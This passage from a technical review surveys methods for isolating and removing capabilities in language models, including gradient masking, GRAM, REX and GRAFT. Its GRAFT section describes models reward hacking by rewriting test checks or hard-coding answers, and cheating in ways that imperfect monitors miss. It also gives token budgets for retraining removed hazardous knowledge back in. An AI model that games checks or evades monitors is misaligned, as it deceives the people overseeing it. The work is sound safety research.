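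A larger test used a model with 0.7 billion weights and targeted virology. In each of the first eight layers, 20 tokens such as "virus", "DNA" and "vaccine" could update only 80 neurons. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on texts about hazardous biology and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the immediate damage wasn't selective. A short round of training on web text repaired most of it. Cloud and colleagues then tested whether the knowledge would come back by training the model on two of the hazardous texts. Its loss ended up 0.18 above the original on hazardous biology and 0.03 above it on web text. The difference is real but small, and training on two texts is a very weak attack.

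### Selective Gradient Masking

In December 2025, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) published a stricter version in *Beyond Data Filtering*, called Selective Gradient Masking. They reserve a small removable part in every layer, typically one of 32 attention heads and 64 of a few thousand MLP neurons. The rest of the network is the general part. The training text falls into three groups, with a different rule for each:

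| Text | Forward pass | Backward pass | What learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as target | Whole network | Gradients of the general part set to zero | Removable part |
| Labelled as general | Removable part set to zero | Normal | General part |
| Unlabelled | Whole network | Normal | Both |

The first rule keeps target knowledge out of the general part. The second trains the general part to work without the removable part. Otherwise, deleting the removable part can give later layers inputs that never occurred in training, as seems to have happened in the virology model. The third covers text that the classifier can't label confidently, which in practice can be most of the text.

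The earlier method blocked gradients at a layer's output. This distorted the gradients of everything further back in the network, and target text still updated some general weights, including the down projections. Shilov and colleagues instead compute all the gradients normally, then discard the ones they don't want.

#### Removing Spanish

They first trained a model with 64 million weights on simple stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the capability to be removed. To imitate a faulty classifier, they left some of the Spanish stories unlabelled.

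Shilov and colleagues measured how much Spanish got into the general part by comparing each model with ordinary ones trained on known amounts of Spanish. When a fifth of the Spanish text was unlabelled, the network trained on 144 million Spanish tokens without any masking. After deletion, it was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% as many. They call this percentage leakage. It is 100% by definition for a filtered model, which learns normally from every Spanish story the filter misses.

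Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about models a thousand times larger. Two languages are also easier to separate than most pairs of skills, because they share few words.

#### Removing biology

The second test is more realistic. Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and used an automatic topic classifier to label biology articles, which made up 3.7% of the text. They added no artificial label errors, but the labels were still imperfect because articles on medicine or the environment contain plenty of biology. They compared the result with weak filtering, which dropped only the biology articles, and strict filtering, which also dropped articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment.

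The researchers converted each loss into a compute penalty, which is easier to interpret. A 95% penalty on biology means that an ordinary model reaches the same biology loss with 5% of the training compute.

| Method | Penalty on biology | Penalty on neighbouring fields | Penalty on general knowledge | Biology tokens needed to restore biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% | 85 million |
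| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% | 92 million |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 99% | 38% | 5–6% | 92 million |
| RMU | – | – | – | 13 million |

(The filtered models gain on general knowledge because they spend the same compute on fewer topics. Shilov and colleagues give their own method's cost as both 5% and 6%.)

The masked model has the least biology knowledge but more knowledge of medicine and chemistry than the strictly filtered one. The last column matters most for a hook. To restore biology, Shilov and colleagues trained all of each model's weights on a mixture of biology and other text until it matched an ordinary model. The masked model needed seven times as many biology tokens as the one treated with RMU. An attacker restoring the masked model would need roughly two thirds as much biology text as the Wikipedia training set contains, which is about 137 million tokens (3.7% of 3.7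 billion).

The filtered models come close to never having had the skill, so they are the right comparison for relearning, and against them the removal looks nearly complete. The masked model starts out slightly worse at everything, which could make it slower to relearn, so Shilov and colleagues repeated the comparison with filtered models that they had stopped training early, at the same level of general knowledge. The masked model then took about as long to relearn as the weakly filtered one, but its biology loss fell faster at the beginning. Apparently some of the knowledge, though not all of it, had remained easy to recover.

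The model was also weak at biology before the deletion, with a penalty of 85% even with the removable part in place. One attention head and 64 neurons per layer seem to be too little to learn the subject properly when nothing else may learn from the labelled articles. So this version works mainly as a form of filtering that tolerates bad labels, not as a competent biology model whose ability the developer can remove. A looser version, with a larger removable part and some shared weights, had a penalty of 30% before deletion and 88% after it. It has more biology ability to remove, but deletion leaves more of that ability behind than either filter does.

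### Absorption

Why would unlabelled biology end up in the removable part, when every weight is free to learn from it? Cloud and colleagues proposed an explanation that they call absorption:

1. Labelled examples build useful machinery in the removable part.
2. That machinery is also active on similar unlabelled text, where it improves the predictions.
3. Less error remains on that text, so the rest of the network has less reason to learn the same thing.

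A toy calculation shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose the right output on target text is T and the network's output is g + r, where g comes from the general part and r from the removable part. If training minimises the squared error, each update is proportional to the remaining error, T − g − r. Labelled examples update only r. Once they have brought r to 0.9T, with g still at 0, the remaining error is 0.1T. Unlabelled examples update both parts, and if both learn at the same speed, each supplies half of the missing 0.1T, so g ends up at 0.05T. Deleting r then leaves 5% of the right output. A filtered model has no r, so g would reach T with enough unlabelled examples.

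The calculation also shows why the removable part has to be switched on for unlabelled text. Cloud and colleagues tested an older design, DEMix, in which each text uses either a target block or a general block, never both. Unlabelled forest stories went through the general block, which therefore had to learn about forests from scratch. Deleting the target block removed the topic only if every story had a label.

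Shilov and colleagues tested for absorption directly by giving a finished bilingual model stories without any masking and measuring how much each part would have changed in proportion to its size. Spanish stories would have changed the removable part much more than English stories did, and more than they would have changed the general part, which fits the theory. However, the general part responded almost as strongly to Spanish as to English, which the theory doesn't obviously predict. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the change matters as well as its size. Because the model had already finished learning, and from perfect labels, the test leaves open the harder question of what happens early in training, when the removable part doesn't know enough to absorb anything.

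### GRAM: one module for each capability

A developer may want to remove different capabilities for different users. With filtering, each combination requires its own training run. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, July 2026) describes gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), a method for getting every combination from one run.

GRAM adds several small modules to the MLP block in every layer, one for each capability that someone might want to remove. The layer's output is

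h_out = Σ mᵢEᵢ(h_in),

where E₁ is the core, a full-sized MLP block, and E₂, E₃ and so on are the modules. Each mᵢ is 1 if that part is on and 0 if it is off, and m₁ is always 1. With four modules, the layer for a user who may have virology but nothing else outputs E₁(h_in) + E₂(h_in), if E₂ is the virology module. A mixture-of-experts model learns which blocks to use, but in GRAM the label on the text decides during training, and the developer decides afterwards.

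Three settings control how well the training isolates each capability:

- The auxiliary factor sets how often text from a special domain comes up. At 3, virology papers appear three times as often as they otherwise would.
- The auxiliary spread sets how much the core learns from special text. On a batch of virology papers, the core and the virology module both run and the module always learns, but the core learns only with this probability.
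- Core robustness is the probability that a randomly chosen module is switched on, and learns, during a batch of general text. It gets the core used to working with or without company.

#### The compute ratio

Roland and colleagues score their models by compute ratio, which is similar to Shilov and colleagues' penalty but runs the other way. They train an ordinary model on all the data, record its loss on each domain as training proceeds, and fit a curve

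L(s) = A(s + s₀)^(−α)

to the loss after s steps. Reading the curve backwards converts any loss into a number of steps. The compute ratio is the number of steps that corresponds to the new model's loss, divided by the number that corresponds to the ordinary model's final loss.

As an invented example, let A = 10, s₀ = 0 and α = 0.15, and let the ordinary model train for 10,000 steps. Its final loss on virology is 10 × 10,000^(−0.15) = 2.51. A second model, with its virology module switched off, has a virology loss of 2.88. The ordinary model reached that loss at step (10 ÷ 2.88)^(1/0.15), or about 4,000, so the second model's compute ratio is about 4,000 ÷ 10,000 = 0.4.

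Most of what makes any text predictable is ordinary grammar and vocabulary, which a model can learn elsewhere, so the 40% figure doesn't mean that the model can do 40% of virology tasks or that 60% of its knowledge is gone. A small test with children's stories shows how much this matters. Roland and colleagues treated four of 48 story topics as removable, and later trained each model on a small sample of the removed topics.

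| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed, then retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Unlearning (MaxEnt) | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The ratio of 0.77 is close to the 0.78 that filtering scores, and the filtered models had never seen a story on the removed topics. Filtering is therefore a much better reference point than zero, and a ratio of 0.77 doesn't mean the removal failed. The text samples also suggest that the removal worked. Given an opening in which Samuel hears a whirring sound outside before dawn, the model with its alien module on wrote about a small glowing alien. With the module off, it wrote a fluent story about tiny robots working in the fields.

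Both settings involve trade-offs. When Roland and colleagues raised the spread from 0 to 1 in these story models, the ratio rose from 0.88 to 1.04 on topics they kept, but also from 0.69 to 0.89 on topics they removed. With core robustness at 0, the core worked well alone (0.98) but worse with a module on (0.87). At 1, the core depended on the modules and fell to 0.79 without them. The researchers recommend values between 0 and 1.

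### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

For the main test, Roland and colleagues trained models with about 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. They added 40 million tokens from each of four special domains: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for a company's private code. Each module had 49 million weights.

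GRAM's results were close to those of data filtering on general text, on the domains it kept and on those it removed. With the virology module on, the compute ratio for virology was about 0.98. Filtering needed five training runs to produce the general model and the four specialised ones, while GRAM needed one. GRAM's four modules can be switched on or off in 16 combinations, and several modules worked together without any loss of performance, although training had never switched them all on at once.

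Increasing the multiplier on a module's output from 0 to 1 gradually restored the capability, while performance on general text stayed the same. Anyone who has the module can therefore turn the capability back on, so a developer who releases the weights would have to leave out the module to prevent this.

A simpler method did almost as well as GRAM. Roland and colleagues trained a model on the general data only, froze it, and then trained one LoRA correction for each domain. These corrections matched GRAM at keeping capabilities, removing them and resisting retraining, but they generally interfered with one another when several were on at once. With accurate labels and one capability at a time, gradient routing may not be worth the trouble.

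#### A small attack

The retraining test used 512 passages from each removed domain, or about 0.5 million tokens. GRAM resisted it about as well as filtering did, while MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains a model to be as uncertain as possible about the target text, lost most of its effect. But 0.5 million tokens is only 1.3% of the text that the ordinary model had seen in each domain, so the result shows that a small attack fails, but not how much text a successful one would need. Roland and colleagues say that their budget represents a limited adversary, and that a larger budget should partly restore the capability even in filtered models. Shilov and colleagues retrained until the knowledge returned, which took 92 million tokens.

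#### From 50 million to 5 billion weights

Roland and colleagues repeated the experiment at seven model sizes, increasing the training data in proportion. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size, and both methods became more effective as the models grew. They suspect that a small model improves at virology mostly by improving at English, which removal doesn't affect, while a larger model learns more that is specific to virology and can therefore be removed.

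Larger models also resisted retraining better, but this is partly due to the test's design. The attack always used 0.5 million tokens, which is more than a fifth of the virology text the smallest model was trained on and about 0.2% of the virology text the largest was trained on. The attack therefore became weaker relative to the original training with each increase in model size.

Another odd result is that the largest GRAM model, with 5 billion weights, did better than expected on the domain it kept. Roland and colleagues trace this to how they combined gradients from small batches, which they changed only for this model, without lowering the auxiliary factor to match. They also ran the two largest sizes just once each. The general trend is probably sound, but the 5-billion-weight result is weak evidence by itself.

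### When half the labels are missing

With perfect labels, GRAM's advantages over filtering are that it is cheaper and more flexible. The argument that it is also better at removing a capability depends on labels being imperfect. Roland and colleagues therefore removed half of the labels from the training data for models with 400 million weights. Filtering and LoRA had to treat the unlabelled text as general, while GRAM switched on every module and trained the whole network on it.

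The compute ratio on removed domains was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for both alternatives, where lower means better removal. GRAM's better removal came with slightly lower general performance (0.96, against 0.99 for filtering). Roland and colleagues suggest absorption is the likely reason but didn't test it. If they are right, GRAM probably depends on absorption even when the labels are perfect, because with a spread of 0.5 the core still learns from half of the virology batches.

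There are two reasons for caution. The usual module sizes didn't work well in this setting, so Roland and colleagues shrank each module from 10% of the ordinary MLP block to 1.25%. A developer who didn't know how many labels were missing might not know which size to choose. They also divided the text into labelled and unlabelled halves without regard to how hard it was to classify. A real classifier tends to miss the documents that look least like its examples, and absorption may work worst on those. The California experiment and the Wikipedia model suggest that absorption extends to related text, but nobody has tested it on documents chosen to evade a classifier.

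### Filtering is a moving target

These comparisons all filter whole documents, but filtering individual tokens works better. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed only the medical tokens from each document and trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights. At the largest size, an ordinary model could match the token-filtered model's loss on medical text with about 1/7,000 of the compute, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. The gap widened with scale, as it did for Roland and colleagues.

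Rathi and Radford also found that even a poor classifier could filter effectively if they set it to remove more text and trained for long enough. This weakens the main argument for gradient routing, which has its largest advantage when labels are bad. Token filtering and gradient routing still need to be compared directly with equally bad labels, and neither Shilov and colleagues nor Roland and colleagues included token filtering.

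The amount of training needed to restore a capability varies even more between experiments. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of the training data of a model with 1 billion weights, then trained it on medical research papers. It caught up with an unfiltered model after 0.10 million tokens, roughly a thousandth of what Shilov and colleagues' filtered models needed and less than Roland and colleagues used in their small attack. Part of the reason may be that the unfiltered model had learned medicine from web pages, so a little training in the style of research papers was enough to match it. The attack also used whichever learning rate worked fastest. The difference between these results means that 92 million tokens isn't a general estimate of how much training restores a removed capability.

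Glarou and Jaggi also show that training can make a model slower to learn the target text than a model that has never seen it. They filtered the data and, after every 50 ordinary training steps, took one step that made the model worse at some of the removed documents. The model then needed 2.09 million tokens to catch up, 20 times as many as with filtering alone, but still only about 0.01% of the tokens in the original training. They list Selective Gradient Masking among the methods they would like to compare.

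### From loss to real capabilities

Shilov and colleagues and Roland and colleagues both measured loss rather than performance on tasks. Higher loss usually means worse performance, but a model can get worse at predicting a field's text and still be able to do work in that field. In the sentences that Roland and colleagues examined word by word, most of the damage from removing a module was to predictions of technical terms such as "fission" and "viral". Shilov and colleagues found that loss rose across biology tokens in general, so a few extreme failures don't explain their average. Neither result shows whether someone could still get useful help from the model with an experiment.

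There is better evidence for filtering. Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to answer questions, and the filtered ones scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. In free answers, the token-filtered model was correct about a tenth as often as the ordinary one. GRAM would probably show something similar, since its results on loss are close to those of filtering, but its models were never trained to follow instructions. Roland and colleagues say they don't know whether such training would strengthen or weaken the separation. If a developer trained the whole network on questions about virology with the module on, the core might well learn some of the information stored in the module.

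Even perfect isolation wouldn't stop a model from using information that a user supplies. Shilov and colleagues expect their models to be able to use dangerous facts pasted into the prompt, as models trained on filtered data can.

Some capabilities may also overlap too much to separate. Much of what a person needs to know to make a biological weapon is ordinary biology. Cloud and colleagues argue that routing could remove capabilities more narrowly than filtering can, but accept that some harm to related skills may be unavoidable. The Wikipedia model's 38% penalty on medicine, chemistry and the environment would be a serious drawback for anyone who wanted those subjects. Text about virology, nuclear physics or Lisp is fairly distinct, but persuasion and planning appear in nearly all training text, and it isn't clear what a developer would label.

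The largest of these models has 5 billion weights, and all of the models had to be trained from scratch under the routing rules. Later work has applied gradient routing to larger models by adding removable parts to models that were already trained. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) did this with models of up to 32 billion weights, but its aim was to keep them from learning to cheat during later training, which is easier than removing something they already know. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applied Selective Gradient Masking's rule to an expanded version of a trained model, which still scored 68.4% on a test of hazardous knowledge after the new part was removed. The rule had kept new hazardous knowledge out of the original weights but had not removed the knowledge already there.

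## Moving a capability into a removable part after pretraining

Gradient routing, Selective Gradient Masking and GRAM keep a capability out of the general part of a network from the first training step. It is too late to do this with a finished model, because the knowledge is already spread through weights that the model also uses for other things.

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Forget the Data, Keep the Capability*, tried this kind of separation both early and late. Their model finds pictures of the same person taken by different cameras, and they wanted it to forget half of the people it was trained on. They divided the model into core weights and added weights that they could switch off. They updated the core weights using only pictures of the people to be kept, and the added weights using the full set.

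They prove by induction that the final core contains nothing about the forgotten people if neither its starting weights nor any of its updates depend on those people's pictures. The condition on the starting weights is needed because a core that starts out with traces of the pictures can keep those traces however carefully the later updates are filtered.

| Model | Retrieval score | Attack score |
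|---|---|---|
| Trained on everyone | 88.0 | 0.99 |
| Retrained without the forgotten people | 71.4 | 0.50 |
| Core, separated from the start | 75.3 | 0.51 |
| Core, separated after training on everyone | about 88 | 0.97–0.99 |

The retrieval score is 100 if the right pictures always come first. The attack tries to distinguish pictures of the forgotten people from pictures the model never saw, and a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Late separation didn't reduce accuracy because it removed almost nothing, although Chen and colleagues tested it on only one dataset with one random seed. Early separation worked but lowered the retrieval score by nearly 13 points. About half of that drop comes from keeping only four pictures of each remaining person. When Chen and colleagues kept all the pictures of those people, the core and the retrained model both scored about 82.

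A method for pretrained models therefore has to remove old knowledge from the general weights and keep new knowledge from entering them.

### Copying experts and letting the originals forget

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (October 2026) describes REX, a method that tries to do both in mixture-of-experts models. One of the models it covers, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, has 256 experts in each of its 40 layers. A router scores all of them for each token, the eight with the highest scores process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by score. A shared expert also runs on every token. Because the router picks experts individually, a developer can add or delete some without redesigning the rest of the model.

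REX has five steps:

1. Copy some experts. The researchers run the model on hazardous text and on general text, and count how often the router picks each expert. They copy the eight experts per layer with the largest difference between the two frequencies. The copies are called target experts. The researchers also scale down the originals they copied, to between 0.3 and 0.7 of full strength.
2. Train the two groups on different data. Hazardous text may update only the target experts, and general text only the original ones. Both kinds of text update the router. On general text, the target experts are unavailable, so the originals have to manage without them. Attention, the shared expert and everything else stay frozen.
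3. Delete the target experts.
4. Clean up what is left with RMU, the unlearning method that adds junk to the residual stream on hazardous text.
5. Put the target experts back, fine-tune the whole model, and delete them again before release.

Using the difference in frequencies avoids copying experts that the router picks often for all kinds of tokens. Suppose the router picks one expert for 30% of hazardous tokens and 28% of general ones, and another for 12% of hazardous tokens and 1% of general ones. The second is the better candidate because its difference is 11 points rather than 2, even though the model uses it less. Step 1 scales the original experts down because at full strength they would compete with their copies for hazardous tokens. It doesn't set them to zero because that would badly damage the model's general abilities.

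Two extra terms in the training loss steer the router. Let z be the average share of the selected experts' total weight that goes to target experts. The first term penalises a low share on hazardous text and a high share on general text:

hazardous text: λ₁ × max(0, 0.75 − z)

general text: λ₂ × max(0, z − 0.02)

(For Gemma 4, the first threshold is 0.65.) This doesn't stop a target expert from slipping into the top eight on general text with a very small weight, so the second term compares raw router scores on general text:

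max(0, 0.1 − (s − h)),

where s is the score of the eighth-best original expert and h is the score of the best target expert. If s is 1.20 and h is 1.15, the penalty is 0.05, and it disappears once h falls to 1.10.

As intended, the target experts' share of routing on hazardous biology text rose, from 17–27% to 65–76%. On cybersecurity text, which had far less training material, it reached only 35–47%. Some general text still went to the target experts, up to 20% in one model, which is ten times the first term's target ceiling.

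"Relocation" is slightly misleading, because in four of the six experiments, including the one on biology in Qwen3.5, the target experts remained frozen copies, so nothing moved into them. The copies kept what the originals already had, and training only on general text was supposed to make the originals lose it. Luo and colleagues found that small models stop using an ability long before they lose the underlying representation, which is a reason to expect this kind of forgetting to be slow.

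### How much goes with the experts

The researchers tested REX on three models, with biology and cybersecurity as separate targets. These are scores on WMDP, the multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, where guessing scores 25%:

| Model and subject | Original | Experts deleted | RMU only | Experts deleted, then RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biology | 83.2 | 62.9 | 41.6 | 32.4 |
| Intern-S2, biology | 83.4 | 64.3 | 33.3 | 29.6 |
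| Gemma 4, biology | 78.9 | 70.2 | 48.5 | 33.6 |
| Qwen3.5, cybersecurity | 57.6 | 43.2 | 31.8 | 28.2 |
| Intern-S2, cybersecurity | 58.9 | 45.1 | 30.9 | 26.3 |
| Gemma 4, cybersecurity | 50.8 | 48.1 | 30.9 | 29.4 |

Deleting the experts leaves between 56% and 90% of the original model's advantage over guessing. The relocation is therefore far from complete, and REX would be a weak way to remove knowledge without the cleanup. RMU alone removes more of that advantage than the deletion does in every row, although the two together work best.

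The effect depends on which experts are deleted. Deleting the same number of randomly chosen original experts from Intern-S2 hardly changed its biology score (78.9% on average over five tries, compared with 79.4% before any deletion). The routing losses and the rule that general text can't use the target experts add little to gradient masking. After the target experts were deleted, Intern-S2 scored 68.4% with masking alone and 64.3% with all three methods.

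#### The 48-point drop

After the cleanup, Qwen3.5 scores 80.8% on biology with the target experts put back and 32.4% without them, a drop of 48.4 points. MMLU drops by 2.9 points. Before the cleanup, removing the same experts lowered the biology score by only 18.9 points, from 81.8% to 62.9%. As with P and Q in the earlier example, removing one source of an ability does limited damage while another still works.

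The researchers conclude from the 48.4 points that the target experts store the hazardous knowledge, but this may be only partly right. The cleanup changed experts in just three of Qwen3.5's 40 layers, where it pushes the activity on hazardous text towards a random direction. It left the target experts in those layers untouched, so putting them back may let hazardous tokens avoid the disturbance. Later layers, which the cleanup didn't alter, could then supply knowledge they already had. A simple test would be to put back the target experts in only those three layers. If most of the score returned, the target experts would mostly be restoring access to knowledge stored elsewhere.

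#### The cost to neighbouring subjects

Compared with the original Qwen3.5, the released version loses 5.2 points on MMLU (from 82.4% to 77.2%), because the relocation and the cleanup themselves do some damage. The loss is concentrated in ten biology and health subjects, where accuracy falls from 86.9% to 66.9%. In the other subjects, it falls from 81.7% to 79.0%.

RMU alone does less damage to neighbouring subjects. In Intern-S2, it left accuracy on the biology and health subjects at 85.8%, while REX lowered it to 68.2%. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* interprets this as a sign that RMU only suppresses answers to the hazardous questions and leaves related knowledge in the model. Someone who wants help with a medical question would see the higher accuracy as an advantage. Outside the neighbouring subjects, the largest loss was in Gemma 4, where removing cybersecurity lowered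 the score on school-level maths problems from 71.4% to 53.6%.

### Fine-tuning before and after release

After removing the knowledge, the researchers trained all the weights of each model on 250 million tokens of instruction data, with the life sciences left out. The biology scores before and after were:

| Model that they fine-tuned | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2 → 84.0 | 83.4 → 84.5 | 78.9 → 78.8 |
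| RMU, set up as a competing method | 44.1 → 78.3 | 37.4 → 82.0 | 29.2 → 60.8 |
| RMU, with the same settings as the cleanup | 41.6 → 78.8 | 33.3 → 81.0 | 48.5 → 71.5 |
| REX, without the target experts | 32.4 → 63.0 | 29.6 → 64.6 | 33.6 → 55.7 |
| REX, with the target experts put back and then deleted again | 32.4 → 42.8 | 29.6 → 55.0 | 33.6 → 41.3 |

The abstract compares the last row with the first RMU row. In Qwen3.5, REX rises from 32.4% to 42.8%, while RMU rises from 44.1% to 78.3%. But in the last row, the target experts are in place during the training. The router sends them biology-related tokens, so they absorb many of the updates that would otherwise restore the knowledge, and those updates disappear when the developer deletes the experts again.

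Only someone who has the target experts can do this. A person who downloads the released model doesn't have them, so the row without target experts is the one that applies to released weights. In that row, the score rises by 31 points in Qwen3.5, 35 in Intern-S2 and 22 in Gemma 4. This is a much weaker result than the abstract suggests, and it matters because the paper cites the routine fine-tuning of open-weight models after release as a reason for wanting removal that lasts.

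Even so, after fine-tuning, REX without its target experts scores about 16 points below RMU with the same settings in all three models, so deleting the experts provides some lasting protection. In Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, fine-tuning returned the score almost exactly to its level before the cleanup (62.9% and 64.3%). The training may have undone the RMU step and left the effect of the deletion in place. Gemma 4 fits this explanation less well, since it scored 70.2% before the cleanup and 55.7% after fine-tuning.

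The differences are smaller for cybersecurity. Without the target experts, the three models ended at about 36%, up from 26–29%. With the experts put back and deleted again, the models ended between 27% and 34%.

The REX experiments don't test how easily a determined user could restore the biology, because such a user would train on biology and the fine-tuning data contained no life sciences. Shilov and colleagues did train on the removed subject, counting the tokens needed to bring it back. If 250 million tokens of unrelated text are enough to bring Qwen3.5 back to 63%, a much smaller amount of well-chosen biology text might do the same.

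The comparison is also somewhat unfair to RMU when a developer fine-tunes before release. All the competing methods removed the knowledge before fine-tuning, while REX included a second removal afterwards. A developer could also apply RMU after fine-tuning, or add its saved weight changes again, as McKinney and colleagues did with their own method. A fair test would include these options. REX would still have a practical advantage, because a single fine-tuning run produces both a full model for approved users and a restricted one for everyone else.

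### Catching a behaviour as the model learns it

GRAFT, which Ward and colleagues introduced in October 2026, starts the separation before the model has learned much reward hacking, which means getting a high score by cheating. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program gives each attempt a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded attempts more likely, including any that earned their reward by cheating.

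A developer can add a monitor that flags cheating and penalise the flagged attempts. But no monitor catches everything, and penalising the cheating it catches encourages the kinds it misses. GRAFT leaves the reward unchanged and uses the monitor to decide which part of the model learns from an attempt.

It adds two small groups of neurons, the retain adapter and the forget adapter, to the MLP block in every layer of a frozen model. The block's output becomes

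MLP(x) + retain(x) + forget(x).

| Attempt | Retain adapter | Forget adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Not flagged | On, learns | On, learns |
| Flagged as cheating | On, doesn't learn | On, learns at double strength |
| Separate task where cheating is impossible | On, learns | Off |

The procedure in the last row trains the model to work without the forget adapter, which the developer deletes at the end. The doubling compensates for the retain adapter's missing update. Without the doubling, the model would learn more slowly from flagged attempts than from others, and the monitor would again act as a mild penalty.

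One more change keeps the retain adapter from learning mostly what not to do. Training judges each attempt against the average reward for several attempts at the same problem. Suppose a flagged cheat and an honest solution each earn 1, and two failures earn 0. The average is 0.5, so the three unflagged attempts score +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, which adds up to a push away from what the model was doing. GRAFT leaves flagged attempts out of the average. It is then one third, and the three scores are +2/3, −1/3 and −1/3, which cancel out. (Training then divides all the scores by the spread of the rewards.)

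#### An arithmetic game with an editable test

In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B receives a few numbers and has to combine them to reach a target. It submits an expression along with the program that checks the answer, and it can edit that program. It can cheat by replacing the check with one that always passes, by deleting the rule that each number must be used once, or by changing the problem to an easier one. The monitor catches every cheat of the first kind and none of the others. Ward and colleagues had first trained the model on some examples of cheating so that it would reliably find these tricks, and after this training it cheated in 4.7% of attempts.

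With a penalty on flagged attempts, the model entirely stopped replacing the check, but in about 26% of attempts it deleted the rule about using each number once. A developer relying on the monitor would have seen no cheating. With GRAFT, the model replaced the check in up to 38% of attempts while the forget adapter was on. After that adapter was removed, cheating of all kinds fell to 1.6%. On a version of the game where cheating is impossible, the model solved 79.2% of the problems, compared with 60.2% before the training, a gain of 19 points, though the paper elsewhere gives the gain as roughly 16. When both adapters learned from every attempt, removing one of them left cheating at about 22%, so the routing accounts for most of the reduction.

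Hardly any cheating escaped the monitor, so these results don't show that the forget adapter can absorb cheating that the monitor misses. The model was already earning full reward with the trick that the monitor could detect, so it had little reason to look for others. GRAFT also has less of an advantage when fewer prompts allow cheating. In a version where only half did, telling the model to cheat during training and dropping the instruction afterwards worked just as well.

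The forget adapter learned more than a single way to cheat. On a different set of programming problems, the model with both adapters cheated in 39.6% of attempts, mostly by writing the expected answers directly into its program, which it had never done in training. Without the forget adapter, it cheated in 9.9% of attempts, close to the 11.5% rate before training. But this depended on the prompts resembling those used in training. In four of five versions with less similar prompts, the forget adapter barely affected cheating.

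GRAFT controls the model's tendency to cheat more than its ability to do so. The underlying model is frozen and could already write a test that always passes, so it can still cheat after the forget adapter is deleted.

### When the monitor misses more

Ward and colleagues studied monitor errors more closely in six simple tasks with a model of 135 million weights. In one task, the model answers questions such as what colour a banana is, and gets a bonus on some of them for using the words "indeed", "actually", "exactly" or "quite". The monitor doesn't react to "indeed". A model trained with a penalty learned to say "indeed" all the time. GRAFT had the lowest rate of cheating in these tasks, including the kinds the monitor couldn't see, although it was often worse at the task itself than a model trained with a penalty. (In these experiments, the training steps without the forget adapter used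 the same task with a penalty on flagged attempts, so GRAFT had some help from penalties too.)

They then had the monitor flag only a random 50%, 25% or 10% of the cheats it could recognise. GRAFT still led to less cheating than the penalty at every level, and in many of the tasks it reduced cheating considerably even at 10%.

Changing which cheats the monitor could recognise was more damaging. When Ward and colleagues swapped the visible and invisible cheats in an addition task, the model trained with GRAFT cheated about 60% of the time after removal. They suggest that GRAFT depends on the monitor detecting a substantial share of the cheating. Before training, the swapped monitor could detect only about a fifth of it in the addition task, compared with 41% and 67% in two tasks where GRAFT still worked after the same swap. This share can't be the whole explanation, because the monitor also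 started out detecting only a fifth of the cheating in the task with the banana, and GRAFT worked there. What the forget adapter learns from visible cheats also has to carry over to invisible ones, and a developer who can't detect the invisible ones can't directly check whether it did.

GRAFT also fails if the model cheats so much that it stops producing honest attempts. In one version of a sorting task, the model learned to copy the list back unsorted on every prompt. No attempt contained a sorted list, so the retain adapter had nothing to learn from, and a penalty worked slightly better than GRAFT.

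#### A larger model and recorded transcripts

The largest experiment used supervised training instead of reinforcement learning. Ward and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on transcripts of other models doing programming tasks. Half of the transcripts contained cheating, and the researchers labelled only a fifth of those. They then tested the model on 99 new tasks with a prompt that told it to cheat.

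The model trained with GRAFT never cheated when prompted to, while the untrained model and one trained only on honest transcripts both cheated on roughly 30% of the tasks. GRAFT therefore made the model less likely to cheat than it was before training, which goes beyond keeping it from learning to cheat. Ward and colleagues point out that this isn't always desirable, because the user had asked the model to cheat. Without that prompt, most methods kept cheating below about 5%, and the version of GRAFT without routing solved more of the tasks.

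This is encouraging given the size of the model, but each method had only one training run, and the labels were missing at random. A real monitor tends to miss the same kind of cheating every time, as in the addition task where GRAFT failed.

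## Whether such parts could limit or shut down a deployed model

How useful such a part would be for controlling a model depends on who holds the weights and on whether the aim is to stop the model altogether or to remove one skill. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can switch parts on and off at any time, but it can't change a copy that someone else has obtained through a release or a theft.

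| Who holds the weights | Stopping the model | Taking away one capability |
|---|---|---|
| Only the developer | The developer can stop the service, with or without a hook | The developer can switch the part off for chosen users, who can't retrain the model |
| Anyone, after a release | Nobody can make every holder stop | The developer has to delete the part beforehand, and holders can train the skill back |
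| A thief | Works only if the stolen files lack something the model needs | Works only if the developer kept the part somewhere else |

### On the developer's own servers

A hook that zeroes a neuron adds almost nothing to a developer's power to shut down a model it hosts. Anyone who can use one on a server can also stop the program that runs the model, which is simpler and sure to work. When US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, the company only had to end access to them.

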